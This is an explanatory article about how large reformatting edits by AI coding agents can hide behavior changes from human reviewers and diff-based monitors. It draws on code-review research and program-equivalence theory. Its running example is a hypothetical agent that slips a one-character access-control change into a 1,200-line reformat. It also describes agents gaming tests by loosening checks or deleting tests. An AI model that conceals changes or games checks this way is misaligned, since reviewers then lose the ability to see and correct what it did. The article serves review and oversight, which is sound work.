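# Reformatting as cover for behavior changes in coding agents' edits

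## Diffs, code review and permission for harmless edits

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it goes in. The reviewer almost always reads a diff, which lists the lines removed and added between two versions of the files, rather than the whole program. This works well for small changes, but less well when the author has also re-indented a file or rewrapped its long lines. Those harmless edits fill the diff with extra lines, and the reviewer can miss a change in what the program does among them.

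Human programmers have had this problem for decades. Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit code with little supervision, make it more pressing because they can tidy a thousand lines as easily as ten. They also produce a large share of the changes that need reading. GitHub, the biggest code-hosting site, reported that agents started over 40% of its pull requests (proposed changes) in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026).

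### How a change becomes a diff

Most projects keep their history as commits in Git, a version-control program. GitHub's *Commits* compares making a commit to saving a file. The commit records changes to one or more files, along with their author, the time and a short message. GitHub's *Commits are snapshots, not diffs* (2020) explains that each commit points to a snapshot of all the project's files at one moment. Git computes a diff only when someone requests one. It takes two snapshots, skips the files that are identical in both, and compares the rest line by line.

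GNU's *Comparing and Merging Files* (2023), the manual for a widely used diff program, explains that the program looks for long sequences of lines that both versions share in the same order. It treats the lines between those sequences as differences and calls each group of them a "hunk". In the usual display, a minus sign marks a line found only in the old version, a plus sign marks a line found only in the new version, and three unchanged lines appear on either side for context. The program can often match the same two files in more than one way. If the old file holds the lines a, b, c and the new one holds c, b, a, the program may keep c in place and report the other two as deleted and reinserted, or it may keep b. The program is designed to keep the listing short but takes shortcuts to run faster, so the listing for large files with many differences can be longer than necessary.

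By default, diff matches two lines only if they are identical character for character. Re-indenting a block of 50 lines therefore produces 50 removals and 50 additions, even though only the indentation has changed. GNU diff's `-w` option ignores spaces and tabs within a line, so pure re-indentation disappears from the listing. It does not ignore line breaks, so a long line that a formatter has split in two still appears as one removal and two additions.

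### Who reads the diff

On GitHub, an author submits a change by opening a pull request, a proposal to merge one branch of the code into another. The pull request's page includes the author's description, the commits and the results of automated tests. Its "Files changed" tab shows the diff, on which reviewers comment line by line (GitHub, *About pull requests*).

The reviewer's next steps vary by organisation. At Google, which requires review for almost every change, the reviewer opens the diff, posts comments, waits for a revised version and then marks the change "looks good to me". The reviewer uses that mark to vouch that the code does what its author claims and that other people can understand it. One such mark is enough by default. An owner of that part of the code and someone trained in the language's style must also approve, but one person usually fills all three roles.

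Advinans' *What to look for in a code review*, a copy of Google's guide for reviewers, asks reviewers to look at every line they have been assigned. It says they may sometimes scan over data files and generated code, but should not scan over a human-written function and assume that its contents are fine. A human-written file that an agent has just reformatted does not fit neatly into either category.

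Coding agents such as OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Cursor take a task in ordinary words, plan the work, edit the files, run the tests and try again if any fail. They also refactor, which means restructuring code with the aim of leaving its behavior unchanged. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Refactoring*, found that agents explicitly set out to refactor in 26.1% of the Java commits they examined, a figure that excludes any tidying done in passing.

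Often only one person reads an agent's diff. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology sorted 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025 by who had handled them. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that in 78.9% of cases a single developer read the agent's code, made any needed fixes and merged it. Even in small teams with more than 30 agent pull requests in the period, most still went through one reviewer.

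Some teams add a diff-based monitor, a program or language model that judges an agent's work mainly by reading its diffs. In GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, Andrea Griffiths describes building a workflow of this sort that runs a personal security checklist against each diff and blocks the merge if it finds a critical problem. Such a monitor does not get bored by long diffs, but it starts from the same listing as the human reviewer, including hundreds of lines in which only the spacing has changed. If it reads nothing else, it cannot determine which commands the agent ran or how the finished program behaves.

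### One character in a 1,200-line reformat

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a date bug: exported reports show the wrong month. The faulty line sits in a 1,200-line JavaScript file that also holds the program's access rules. The agent corrects the month. It also changes the file's indentation from two spaces to four and rewraps some long lines, which nobody had requested. Deep in the resulting diff is this:

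```diff
-  canOpen(user, doc) {
-    if (user.suspended) return false;
-    return doc.level < user.clearance;
-  }
+    canOpen(user, doc) {
+        if (user.suspended) return false;
+        return doc.level <= user.clearance;
+    }
```

The edit lets users open documents rated equal to their own clearance, as well as those rated below it, which they could already open. It changes one comparison from "less than" to "less than or equal", and every other change in the excerpt is to spacing.

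The whole diff has about 2,400 marked lines, or slightly fewer if the file has blank lines or lines that start at the margin. The date fix accounts for two of them and the access rule for two more. The access change is also harder to spot because a diff prints all the removals in a group before the additions. Here the old and new comparisons are four lines apart, but in an unbroken group of 60 lines they would be 60 apart and on different screens. A side-by-side display helps by putting them next to each other. The tests may not catch the change either. Tests of one user with far too little clearance and another with plenty will pass on both versions. Only a test in which the two numbers being compared are equal will give different results.

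Reviewers miss slips like this one even in small changes with no reformatting. In *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), 106 developers reviewed a five-file change containing two planted bugs. One was a comparison that read "greater than 2" where the comment above it required level 2 to count as well. The odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first. Position made no difference for the other bug, a missing `break` statement, so the effect doesn't apply to every bug in a late file. The reviewer of the 1,200-line file has a harder job than these developers, whose files were at most 63 lines long and who could read the rule a few lines above the mistake.

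### What the developer did not ask for

The developer in the example asked for the right month. They did not add that the access rules should stay the same or that suspended users should remain suspended, because such a list would never end. Instead of that list, a specification can include a frame condition, which defines what an operation may change and, by implication, what it must leave alone. People who hand a task to a colleague usually leave the frame condition unstated and rely on common sense. With an agent, somebody has to choose one, and there are roughly two options.

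One is to forbid every unrequested change. The agent may touch the line that computes the month and whatever that fix strictly requires, and nothing else. The other is to allow unrequested changes so long as they leave the meaning of the code alone. Re-indenting would then be fine, and so would renaming a local variable. (Specification theory has a name for changes to stored details that leave their meaning as it was: benevolent side effects.)

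The new comparison breaks both rules, but the violation is easier to detect under the strict one. A one-line bug fix should not produce 2,400 marked lines, so a reviewer applying the strict rule can reject the diff for its size alone, without understanding the changes. Under the permissive rule, the size of the diff doesn't show whether the rule was broken. A person or a tool has to check that each of about 1,200 altered lines still means what it meant before, and the length of the diff makes that difficult.

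The strict rule also has drawbacks. A fix in one place can require edits in others, so someone has to decide what "nothing else" covers. A codebase will also get messier if nobody may clean up code while making other changes. Google's *Small CLs* (a CL, or changelist, is Google's term for a change sent for review) lets authors include small cleanups, such as a better variable name, in a bug fix. It leaves authors and reviewers to decide when a refactoring is large enough to make the review harder.

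For larger cleanups, the usual advice is to allow them but submit them separately. Under the reviewer guide that Advinans copied, an author who wants to reformat a whole file should send the reformatting as one change and the functional edits as another. Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, recommends the same for refactoring, partly because reviewers can evaluate a change more quickly when it only moves code. In *Structure & Behavior PRs*, the programmer Kent Beck says he would never mix structure and behavior changes in one pull request, and would label each pull request so that reviewers know what to expect. He predicts that reviewers will approve the structure-only ones quickly.

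That speed is attractive, but it could also let a behavior change slip through. If the agent in the example had followed the advice, the developer would have received a tiny pull request with the date fix and a huge one, labelled as formatting, that contained the altered comparison. *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You* (Danjou, 2026) suggests a spot check for a pure refactoring whose tests pass, so that reviewers can save their attention for changes in behavior. Danjou's company builds software that automates merging, but the advice is reasonable for anyone with more pull requests than they have time to review, provided that the refactoring is pure. The label is only a claim by the pull request's author. Splitting the work makes that claim much easier to test, because any behavioral difference in the formatting change is by definition an error, but someone still has to check for one.

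### Four explanations for the same line

Suppose the reviewer does spot the new comparison. How did it get there?

The change may have been an accident. An agent can reformat a file by regenerating the whole text instead of running a formatting tool, and it may have gotten one character wrong out of tens of thousands. Or the agent may have been careless, meaning it skipped an ordinary precaution that would have prevented the change, such as using the formatting tool or comparing the two versions with spacing ignored. Carelessness also covers a well-meant repair, in which the agent took "less than" for a mistake, changed it without looking up the rule, and left the change out of the description.

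The agent may instead be gaming a check. Suppose an automated test was failing because its sample user had a clearance equal to the document's level. The agent could loosen the comparison to get the passing test it was working towards. Griffiths warns reviewers about cruder versions, in which agents whose code fails the automated checks remove the tests, skip a step, or add a fragment that makes a failing command count as a success. Even if the agent didn't plan the reformat as cover, the harmless changes make the behavior-altering one harder to notice, just as they would if that change were an accident.

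Reformatting is intended as cover only in cases of deliberate concealment. The agent's goal is then to loosen the access rule, and it reformats the file so that the reviewer will miss that change. The goal might have emerged in the agent's own planning or come from a person who instructed it.

Reviewers often cannot tell these cases apart from the diff alone. Git computes a diff only from two versions of the files, so four different histories that end in the same two versions give the same diff. A deleted test or a lowered coverage threshold in the same pull request is a sign of gaming, which is why Griffiths has reviewers look at changes to tests and build settings before they read any application code. The running example has no such sign.

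Evidence from outside the diff is better for telling an accident from concealment. A log of the agent's commands would show whether it ran a formatter or retyped the file, and whether a test was failing just before the comparison changed. Similar cases would also help, because accidental slips should tighten access rules about as often as they loosen them and mostly affect unimportant lines, whereas concealed changes should cluster where they are useful to someone. Well-meant repairs might cluster too, so such a pattern would not be conclusive. The reviewer can reject the line without knowing which explanation is right, but the next step depends on it. After an accident, it may be enough to make the agent use a formatting tool, while after concealment somebody should review everything else that agent has merged.

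## When an edit preserves behavior

The permissive rule lets an agent change anything about the code except its meaning. To apply it, a reviewer needs a test for whether two versions of the code mean the same thing, and programming theory has had one since the 1970s. The test deals with data inside a running program, but it also applies to source files, and it shows why some edits that look harmless fail.

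### Stored details and what they stand for

Programs often store more detail than they need. A set has members but no order, yet a program that keeps a set as a list has to put the members in some order. The stored details, including the order, are the concrete state. What they stand for, in this case the set, is the abstract state. An abstraction function, written A, maps each concrete state to the abstract state it represents:

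- A([3, 1, 2]) = {1, 2, 3}
- A([1, 2, 3]) = {1, 2, 3}
- A([1, 2]) = {1, 2}

Sorting the first list gives the second, which represents the same set, but dropping the 3 gives the third, which represents a different set. In general, an operation has a benevolent side effect if it changes the concrete state from c to a different state c′ but A(c′) = A(c).

The idea goes back to Tony Hoare's 1972 paper *Proof of correctness of data representations*, which offered a simpler way to prove programs correct and some new insight into functions with side effects. *Allowing State Changes in Specifications*, by Barnett, Naumann and colleagues, cites that paper for the phrase "benevolent side-effects".

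Their main example is a lookup that fills a cache. Suppose the agent from the running example decides access checks are slow and makes `canOpen` cache its results. Ana has clearance 3 and the budget document has level 2. On the first call, `canOpen` checks that 2 is less than 3, stores "Ana, budget: true" in the cache and returns true. The concrete state has changed, because the cache was empty and now has an entry. The abstract state consists of the users, their clearances and suspensions, and the documents' levels. None of that has changed, so the side effect is benevolent.

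Now an administrator suspends Ana. Under the access rule, suspended users can't open anything, but the cache still holds "true", and the next call returns it. The abstraction function can ignore the cache only while every stored answer matches what the rule would give now. Programmers call this kind of condition a representation invariant, and course notes from MIT recommend it for catching bugs caused by a corrupted data structure. A concrete state that breaks the invariant doesn't represent any abstract state, so A has no value there and the equation can't hold. The code that suspends Ana has to delete her cache entries to keep the invariant, but that code won't appear in the diff if the agent didn't change it.

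For edits, the definition's concrete state is the source text, and its abstract state is what the program does. Re-indenting `canOpen` changes only the text, while the altered comparison also changes what the program does. An edit that adds a cache changes what the program does internally and preserves behavior only if all the new side effects are benevolent.

### Side effects that callers cannot see

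Checking the equation for one operation does not prove that the rest of the program is unaffected. Tennent writes in *Correctness of Data Representations in Algol-like Languages* that Hoare called the validity of his own method "a fairly obvious theorem". But a rigorous proof for realistic languages turned out to be hard, because researchers lacked a satisfactory account of how local variables behave when procedures can take other procedures as arguments.

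Much of the later work came out of a problem with assertions, which are conditions that a programmer writes into the code for a tool to check, such as "these two objects are equal". Programmers usually want to switch the checks on for testing and off afterwards without changing what the program does. The obvious precaution is to let assertions call only pure methods, which have no side effects.

*Extensions of the theory of observational purity* (Cok and Leavens, 2008) distinguishes three levels of purity. A strongly pure method has no side effects beyond using time and some temporary memory. A weakly pure method may also create new objects but does not change existing ones. An observationally pure method may change existing objects as long as the changes stay confined and are invisible to the rest of the program.

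JML, a language for specifying Java programs, required weak purity, which caused trouble with `equals`, the method Java programs use to compare objects. Specifications of lists and other collections need to call `equals`, so it had to be pure. Every Java class inherits the method and, under JML's rules, would inherit the purity requirement too. But some classes' `equals` methods update a hidden cache or run a deferred computation. The rule excluded these methods even though callers could not notice their side effects. Barnett and colleagues describe two other approaches. ESC/Java banned function calls from specifications altogether, while Eiffel discouraged functions with side effects but did not check for them.

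Barnett and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, that an assertion calling the method must be equivalent to `skip`, a statement that does nothing, wherever the assertion appears outside the method's own class. The hard part is meeting this requirement everywhere. They take a class that caches the results of an expensive function in a table and add a one-line method, `leak`, which returns the number of entries in the table. If the table starts empty and an assertion calls the cached function once, `leak` then returns 1 with assertion checking on and 0 with it off. Adding `leak` means the cached function is no longer observationally pure, even though its own code hasn't changed.

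Another of their examples is a method that throws an exception if the answer is already in the cache. It never reveals the cache's contents directly, but its caller learns whether somebody has asked the same question before.

For this reason, Naumann, in *Observational Purity and Encapsulation*, treats observational purity as a property of a whole class, whereas stricter kinds of purity are properties of a single procedure. The proof starts by defining which states should look alike from outside. For the cache, two states look alike if every stored answer in both is correct and they agree on everything outside the cache. The proof then has to show that each method in the class, given two states that look alike, returns matching results and leaves two states that still look alike. Without the condition that stored answers are correct, two states whose caches held different answers to the same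 question could count as alike, even though asking that question would give different results.

One way to check is to use information-flow analysis, a computer security technique that tracks whether secret data can affect public results. Barnett and colleagues mark the cache as secret and run the analysis on the class. Because a cached function returns something from the cache, the programmer also has to prove that the returned value equals what a fresh computation would give. The other way is to compare the method with a simpler one. *Observational purity and encapsulation* (2007), the journal version of Naumann's paper, shows that a method is observationally pure if it simulates a weakly pure method. For the cache, the weakly pure method would be the same function with no cache. Naumann also requires the simpler method to finish whenever the cached one does, because the theory compares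 only runs that finish, and a method that never finished would otherwise match anything.

Encapsulation, keeping outside code away from a class's internal data, makes these proofs manageable. If no outside code can reach the cache, only the methods of one class need checking. In Java, marking the cache `private` does not guarantee this, because a method of the class can still give outside code a reference to it. Banerjee and Naumann write in *State Based Encapsulation for Modular Reasoning about Behavior-Preserving Refactorings* that, with proper encapsulation, a programmer can change how a class stores its data without affecting the correctness of programs that use it. Cok and Leavens found whole classes too coarse a unit for practical use, since often only one or two methods use a cache. They proposed marking the hidden fields `secret` and the methods allowed to change them `query`, so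 that a tool could check a smaller group of methods.

Code review examines one diff at a time, so it can miss a problem that is split across two. Suppose a reviewer approves the cached `canOpen` in March, after checking that suspensions clear the cache. In June, an agent adds a `cacheSize` method for a dashboard. The June diff is three lines that read a number and change nothing. But outside code can now detect calls to `canOpen` by checking the cache size, so the argument for approving the March edit no longer holds.

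### Permission to change hidden variables

A frame condition often takes the form of a modifies list, which names the variables that a procedure may change. Such a list is hard to write for a real procedure. Leino and Nelson, in *Data abstraction and information hiding*, use the example of `putchar`, the C procedure that writes one character of output. A call to it may change output buffers, the internal state of disk and network drivers, the registers of the devices, and the disk and network themselves. The list is long, but the bigger problem is that most of these variables belong to other modules, and the programmer who declares `putchar` cannot name them.

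Leino and Nelson instead list a single abstract variable, the sequence of bytes written so far, and treat the buffers and devices as its concrete representation. They connect the two with abstraction dependencies, each of which declares that a particular concrete variable helps represent a particular abstract one. The declaration does not reveal the abstraction function, which can stay inside a more private module. It lets a checker infer that a procedure permitted to modify the output may also modify the buffer, and that other code writing directly to the buffer may change the output.

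Hoare's original method required all the concrete variables behind an abstraction to be in one module, and abstraction dependencies remove that restriction. Leino and Nelson proved that checking each module separately is still sound for what they call static dependencies, but they had no such proof for dynamic dependencies, in which a variable's value depends on the contents of another object.

A procedure with an empty modifies list might still change some hidden details and then restore their meaning. *A myth in the modular specification of programs* (Leino, 1995) considers a set membership test that removes the element, checks whether the set got smaller, and puts the element back if it did. The set ends up as it started, so the test can seem to modify nothing.

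Leino calls this a myth. Suppose the set keeps two counters, one for additions and one for removals, and computes its size by subtracting the second from the first. After five additions and two removals, the size is three. Testing for an element that is present raises the counters to six and three, so the size is still three. But another method of the same class might read the additions counter before and after the test, and a programmer could use the empty modifies list to prove, wrongly, that the counter stayed at five.

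Leino also argues against letting every procedure change any concrete variable at any time. A method might fill in a matrix and then call an inherited method to swap two unrelated fields. Because the matrix is a concrete variable, the swap could overwrite it before the first method had finished using it. Leino's solution is for the membership test's specification to let the test modify the set's representation, provided that the abstract set has the same value afterwards.

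Instructions to a coding agent have the same three options. "Change nothing else" matches the empty list, and "tidy whatever you like" is close to the blanket permission. An instruction modelled on Leino's solution would specify which details the agent may change and which results must stay the same, so a reviewer could at least check an edit against it. For example, it could allow changes to spacing and local variable names in one file, provided every exported function gives its callers the same results.

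### Equivalence depends on the observer

"The same results for callers" also leaves out a good deal. D’Silva, Payer and Song, in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, give two tiny programs that show the problem:

| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | x = 5 | x = 3 |
| Second step | y = x + 1 | y = x + 3 |
| Final value of y | 6 | 6 |

Someone who sees only the final value of y cannot tell the programs apart, but someone who also sees x can. Knowing only whether each variable is odd or even isn't enough, because 5 and 3 are both odd. Also counting the statements each program executes doesn't help, since both execute two.

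The formal definition therefore includes the observer. Let obs(r) be what a given observer sees of a run r. Two programs are equivalent for that observer if anything the observer could see from a run of either program could also come from some run of the other. An edit preserves behavior for that observer if the old and new versions are equivalent. Without a choice of obs, the question of whether an edit preserves behavior has no definite answer. D'Silva and colleagues note that compiler research usually leaves this choice implicit.

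The same goes for abstraction functions. Treating a list as a set is safe only for observers that cannot access the order or whose results don't depend on it.

**Layout.** Re-indenting JavaScript rarely changes what it does, but in Python, indentation determines which lines belong to a loop or a condition:

```python
for doc in docs:
    if doc.level < user.clearance:
        visible.append(doc)
        count += 1
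```

For example, a Python loop might count the documents that a user may open, with its last line indented under the permission check so that it increments the count only for those documents. If an edit moves that line four spaces to the left, the loop counts every document. The change doesn't appear in a diff that ignores whitespace, which is the natural way to read a re-indented file. Shifting the whole block by the same amount would preserve behavior, so a reviewer has to look at the surrounding lines to classify an indentation change.

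In JavaScript, a line break straight after `return` ends the statement, so the function returns `undefined`. Rewrapping the last line of `canOpen` that way would lock every user out of every document, because the caller would treat `undefined` as false. Re-indenting the text inside a multi-line string also changes the program's data, because the spaces are part of the string.

Reordering `#include` lines can change how a C program behaves, because each line pastes in another file's text and earlier files can affect later ones. Suppose `config.h` sets a maximum length of 1,024, while `buffer.h` uses 256 unless an earlier file has set a maximum. With `config.h` first, a buffer declared in `buffer.h` has room for 1,024 characters. Sorting the two lines alphabetically puts `buffer.h` first and cuts that to 256. The compiler may warn that `config.h` redefines the maximum, but the program can still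 build.

Web servers have a similar problem with middleware, the functions that each request passes through in turn. If the login check comes before the function that serves private files, only logged-in users can get the files. If someone swaps the two lines that register these functions, anyone can get them. The diff shows one line moving past the other, with the text of both unchanged.

Reordering a list can change behavior even when the program that owns the list treats it as a set. Suppose a file lists the people who may approve a payment, and the program that owns it checks only whether a name is present. Sorting the names is harmless for that program. But a second program may read the same file and send urgent requests to whoever comes first. That program depends on the order, so sorting the names changes who gets the requests. A reviewer can't see this in the first program's diff,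 because the second program's code is somewhere else.

Barnett and colleagues choose not to count memory use or power consumption as observable. They also accept methods that write to a log file, provided that the rest of the program does not read it. These choices suit their purpose, which is to keep assertions from interfering with a program, but they work less well as a general rule for edits. A cached lookup is usually faster the second time, so anyone who can time it may learn that somebody has already made the same lookup. People or other programs may also read a log file that the program itself never reads. If an alarm goes off whenever "access denied" appears in the log, an agent that rewords the message to "permission refused" disables the alarm.

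The permissive rule is still meaningful in each of these cases, but its usual wording, "without changing what it does," is incomplete. It needs a list of who must see no change, and the people who give the instruction often don't know the whole list. The equivalence-checking tools in a later section also depend on a choice of observer.

### Proved equivalent, but less secure

Even a mathematical proof that two programs are equivalent covers only the behavior that its definition of equivalence counts as observable. The best-studied examples come from compilers, which rewrite programs to run faster. Researchers have proved many of these rewrites correct, but D'Silva and colleagues show that several of them can still remove a security protection the programmer added.

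In one example, a function reads a password into a 64-byte buffer, computes a hash (a scrambled form) of it, fills the buffer with zeros so the password does not linger in memory, and returns the hash. Nothing in the program reads the buffer after it is zeroed, so the compiler treats the zero-filling as a dead store, a write whose value is never used, and may delete it. The function would still return the same hash, but an attacker may then be able to read the password through a memory bug elsewhere in the program.

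The proof of correctness is sound, but it tracks the program's variables for an idealized machine, where a local variable's contents disappear when its function returns. On a real machine, the old bytes stay in memory until something overwrites them. Programmers can avoid this particular problem with functions designed for it, such as Microsoft's `SecureZeroMemory()`.

Other rewrites affect timing. D'Silva and colleagues describe a function with two branches, one for a particular key and one for every other key. Both branches are written to do the same amount of arithmetic, so that an attacker cannot tell from the running time which one ran. In the second branch, the same multiplication and addition appear three times. The compiler changes the code to do that calculation once and multiply the result by three. The function still returns the correct answers, but the second branch is now faster,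 so an attacker can tell the branches apart by timing them.

A coding agent can make both of these changes by hand, since "remove assignments whose values are never used" and "simplify repeated expressions" are ordinary cleanup tasks. A reviewer who knows only that the function returns the same hash would have good reason to approve deleting the zero-filling, and the test suite would pass.

Another problem can arise when an edit settles a choice that the specification left open. Theorists call this refinement, meaning that the new version does only things the old version could have done. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives an example of a refinement that is unsafe. A system holds a secret bit h and outputs 0, 1 or h, with nothing determining which. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever h is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing about the secret. If an edit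 makes the system always output h, every run of the new system was a possible run of the old one, but every run now reveals the secret.

Secrecy is a property of a system's whole set of runs, not of individual runs. Let T be the set of all runs a system can produce. An ordinary requirement, such as "never write to the network after reading a file", corresponds to a set P of acceptable runs, and the system meets it if T ⊆ P. If an edit only removes runs from T, the rest are still in P, so the requirement still holds. A secrecy requirement corresponds to a collection H of acceptable sets of runs, and the system meets it if T ∈ H. Removing runs can violate this requirement, because the smaller set may not be in H even though T was. Clarkson and Schneider call requirements of this second form hyperproperties.

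Suppose a staff directory returns names in no particular order, and an agent edits it to sort them by salary. The original specification allowed any order, so the edit still meets it, and a test that checks whether the right names are present will pass. But anyone who reads the directory can now work out who earns more than whom, so the order has become a covert channel, a way of passing information through a choice that was meant to carry none.

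No single run of the directory exposes the leak. Finkbeiner (2025) explains in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* that judging information flow requires analyzing how several executions relate. For example, we could run the directory twice with the same names but different salaries. If the order changes, the salaries are affecting the output. Clarkson and Schneider describe a general version of this method, which combines copies of a program and checks them together. They prove that it works for requirements whose violations always show up in some fixed number of runs.

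### What a stronger observer costs

The edits in these examples count as preserving behavior only because the examples assume the wrong observer. Deleting the zero-filling changes behavior for an observer who can read leftover memory, and simplifying one of the two branches changes it for an observer with a clock. *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement*, by Alur, Černý and Zdancewic, defines secrecy with the observer's power to distinguish runs as a parameter. It also defines a stricter form of refinement, in which the new version may leak a secret only if the original specification leaks it too. The gap between equivalence and security therefore comes from the choice of observer, and people can close it case by case, though doing so has drawbacks.

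Checking whether an edit introduces a new leak can be harder than checking whether it is correct. For dead-store removal, Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved that the correctness of the compiler's change can be checked in polynomial time, which roughly means that the work stays manageable as programs grow. Checking whether the same change introduced a new leak is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every program. Even for programs with a finite number of states, the problem is PSPACE-hard, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve such problems.

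The result doesn't rule out useful tools. Deng and Namjoshi also give a polynomial-time method for removing dead stores safely. It is approximate, so it sometimes keeps a store that it could have removed. They also show that for several other compiler rewrites, a correct rewrite is automatically a secure one. Wiping extra memory is a less attractive alternative. Deng and Namjoshi (2018) point out in *Securing A Compiler Transformation* that clearing all potentially sensitive data before each untrusted call may do more work than necessary, because the analysis that identifies such data is approximate.

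Assuming a stronger observer also rules out more edits, including good ones. If the observer has a precise clock, almost any speedup counts as a change in behavior. D'Silva and colleagues estimate that turning off all compiler optimizations and running the code in step with its source could make programs about five times slower. Stricter secrecy rules can also exclude harmless randomness. According to Clarkson and Schneider, some policies that survive refinement require a system to look deterministic to anyone without access to the secrets. The original system in their example, which might output 0 or 1 for no reason, would fail that requirement even before refinement.

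These drawbacks are a reason to choose observers separately for different parts of a program. In the 1,200-line file, most of the report-formatting code probably needs to look unchanged only to its callers and to whatever reads its output. The access rules need further checks, such as on the log messages and the order in which the rules run. Code that handles passwords may need an observer that can measure timing and inspect memory. Somebody has to choose the observers before the agent starts work, because a reviewer who sees only the finished diff may not know about the alarm that reads the log.

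## How large changes hide small ones

A reviewer who knows exactly which behavior must stay the same still has to find the line that changes it. This is hard in a long diff, even when every removed and added line is shown accurately and in full, because a harmless line takes about as long to read as the line that matters.

### One line in 1,200

The agent in the running example altered about 1,200 lines, and one of those edits changed who may open a document. If a reviewer needs five seconds to compare an old line with its new version, reading the whole diff would take 100 minutes, with only five seconds spent on the access rule. Without the reformatting, the reviewer would have had only the date fix and the access rule to compare, which would have taken ten seconds.

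Few people will spend 100 minutes on a date bug. A reviewer who allows ten minutes can look at every line for half a second, which is probably too short to notice that `<` has become `<=`. If they instead check 120 randomly chosen lines properly and skip the rest, they have a 10% chance of reading the changed line.

Random checks are much better at finding common mistakes than rare ones. If the agent had damaged 5% of the lines, a random sample of 60 would include at least one damaged line about 95% of the time. If only one line is wrong, the same sample has a 5% chance of including it. So the spot check that Danjou suggests for refactorings can catch an agent that damaged lines throughout the file, but it will probably miss a single altered line.

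A reviewer who assumes that the next line contains only a spacing change will be right for 1,198 of the 1,200 lines. After a few hundred lines, close reading starts to feel like wasted effort, which makes the other two even easier to miss. A display that ignores spacing would remove most of this diff, but it would not help if the agent had renamed a common variable instead.

### How mixed ordinary commits are

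Human programmers also make what researchers call tangled changes, which are commits or pull requests that combine edits made for different purposes. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2020) measured tangling line by line in 3,498 commits that fixed 2,328 bugs in 28 Java projects. Four researchers independently labelled each of the 289,904 changed lines, and a label counted if at least three agreed.

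| Purpose of the changed line | All files | Production code |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the bug | 25.1% | 49.2% |
| Tests | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Documentation | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| Whitespace | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Refactoring | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Unrelated improvement | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Not part of the fix, but of disputed purpose | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| Possibly part of the fix, no agreement | 8.9% | 14.3% |

Production code here means the Java files that make up the program itself, without its tests and examples. The table pools all the lines, so commits with a lot of documentation or reformatting weigh heavily in it. For a typical commit, the paper's abstract estimates that 17% to 32% of all changes belong to the fix, and 66% to 87% of those in production code. (The results section gives 22% to 38% for all changes.)

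Most of the lines outside the fix are ones a reviewer would want to see, since a good bug fix often comes with a new test. Whitespace changes and refactoring, which are supposed to leave behavior alone, make up 5.9% of all changed lines and 11.1% of those in production code. However, 46.9% of the commits include some whitespace changes in production code, usually in less than 40% of the changed lines there.

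A reviewer can't treat a little reformatting as a warning sign, because nearly half of ordinary bug fixes include some. But a bug fix in which over 99% of the changed lines differ only in layout would be far outside the usual range. No commit in the collection consisted of whitespace changes alone, as expected in a collection of bug fixes. The data don't measure how often projects reformat whole files.

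The researchers' disagreements are also relevant to code review. They only had to decide what each line was for, without also looking for bugs or holding up a merge. They still failed to agree on 14.3% of the production lines, mostly because some of them saw part of the fix where others saw a refactoring or an unrelated improvement. Herbold and colleagues estimate that individual labellers also made random mistakes on about 9% of production lines. In an earlier study they describe, Herzig and Zeller could not decide whether 2,498 of 3,047 bug-fixing commits were tangled. Of the 549 they could classify, 298 were tangled.

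If an agent renames `canOpen` to `mayOpen`, every line that calls the function changes, but none does anything new. In *Non-Essential Changes in Version Histories*, Kawrykow and Robillard call such edits, and refactorings of local variables, non-essential changes. They built a tool to detect them. Kawrykow's thesis, *Enabling Precise Interpretations of Software Change*, applies the technique to more than 30,000 sets of changes from ten open-source Java systems. Between 3% and 26% of the modified code lines were entirely non-essential, as were between 2% and 16% of the updates to methods.

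At the upper end of that range, about a quarter of the lines a reviewer reads cannot contain the bug, provided that each rename is correct. That extra reading matters, but it is modest compared with the running example. Both projects also studied Java code that people wrote before coding agents made large cleanups so easy.

### Human reviewers and long changes

These counts show how much harmless material reviewers face, but not whether it makes them miss bugs. The experiment by Fregnan and colleagues on file order partly answers that question. When the file with the faulty comparison came first, 34 of 56 developers found the bug, against 18 of 50 when it came last. For the missing `break`, 26 of 50 found it when its file came first and 24 of 56 when it came last, a difference that could easily be chance.

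One possible reason is that a missing `break` spoils a visible pattern, because every other case ends with one. The faulty comparison looks normal until the reader checks it against the comment above. The experiment did not test this explanation. If it is right, the altered access rule is the kind of bug a tired reader would miss, since `<=` looks as natural there as `<`.

The developers had the first file on their screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Most of them (72.6%) said the position of the faulty comparison made no difference to whether they found it. Reviewers may therefore be unable to tell when their attention has dropped, so a reviewer's claim to have read all of a long diff is weak evidence that they read the end carefully.

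The change was only about 250 lines. Fregnan and colleagues expected a stronger effect in a larger change but kept this one short because more volunteers would probably have quit a longer review. Any experiment with a 2,400-line diff has the same problem. The people who finish it will be unusually patient, so their results will overstate how well long reviews work.

Records of real projects include much larger changes, but they show reviewers' comments rather than the bugs reviewers missed. In the same study, the researchers examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, and 26,685 of those pull requests had at least one review comment. Files shown later received fewer comments, even after the researchers allowed for the number of changed lines, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test. Reviewers may have lost attention as they read, or they may have mentioned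 a recurring problem only once, in the first file where they saw it.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 merged pull requests that changed at least two files in *Does Order Matter?*. Each additional file lowered the odds that a given file would receive any comment by about 8.7%, which compounds to about 60% for ten more files. Some of that drop is probably harmless, because a pull request that changes 40 files may be a rename in which most files need no comment.

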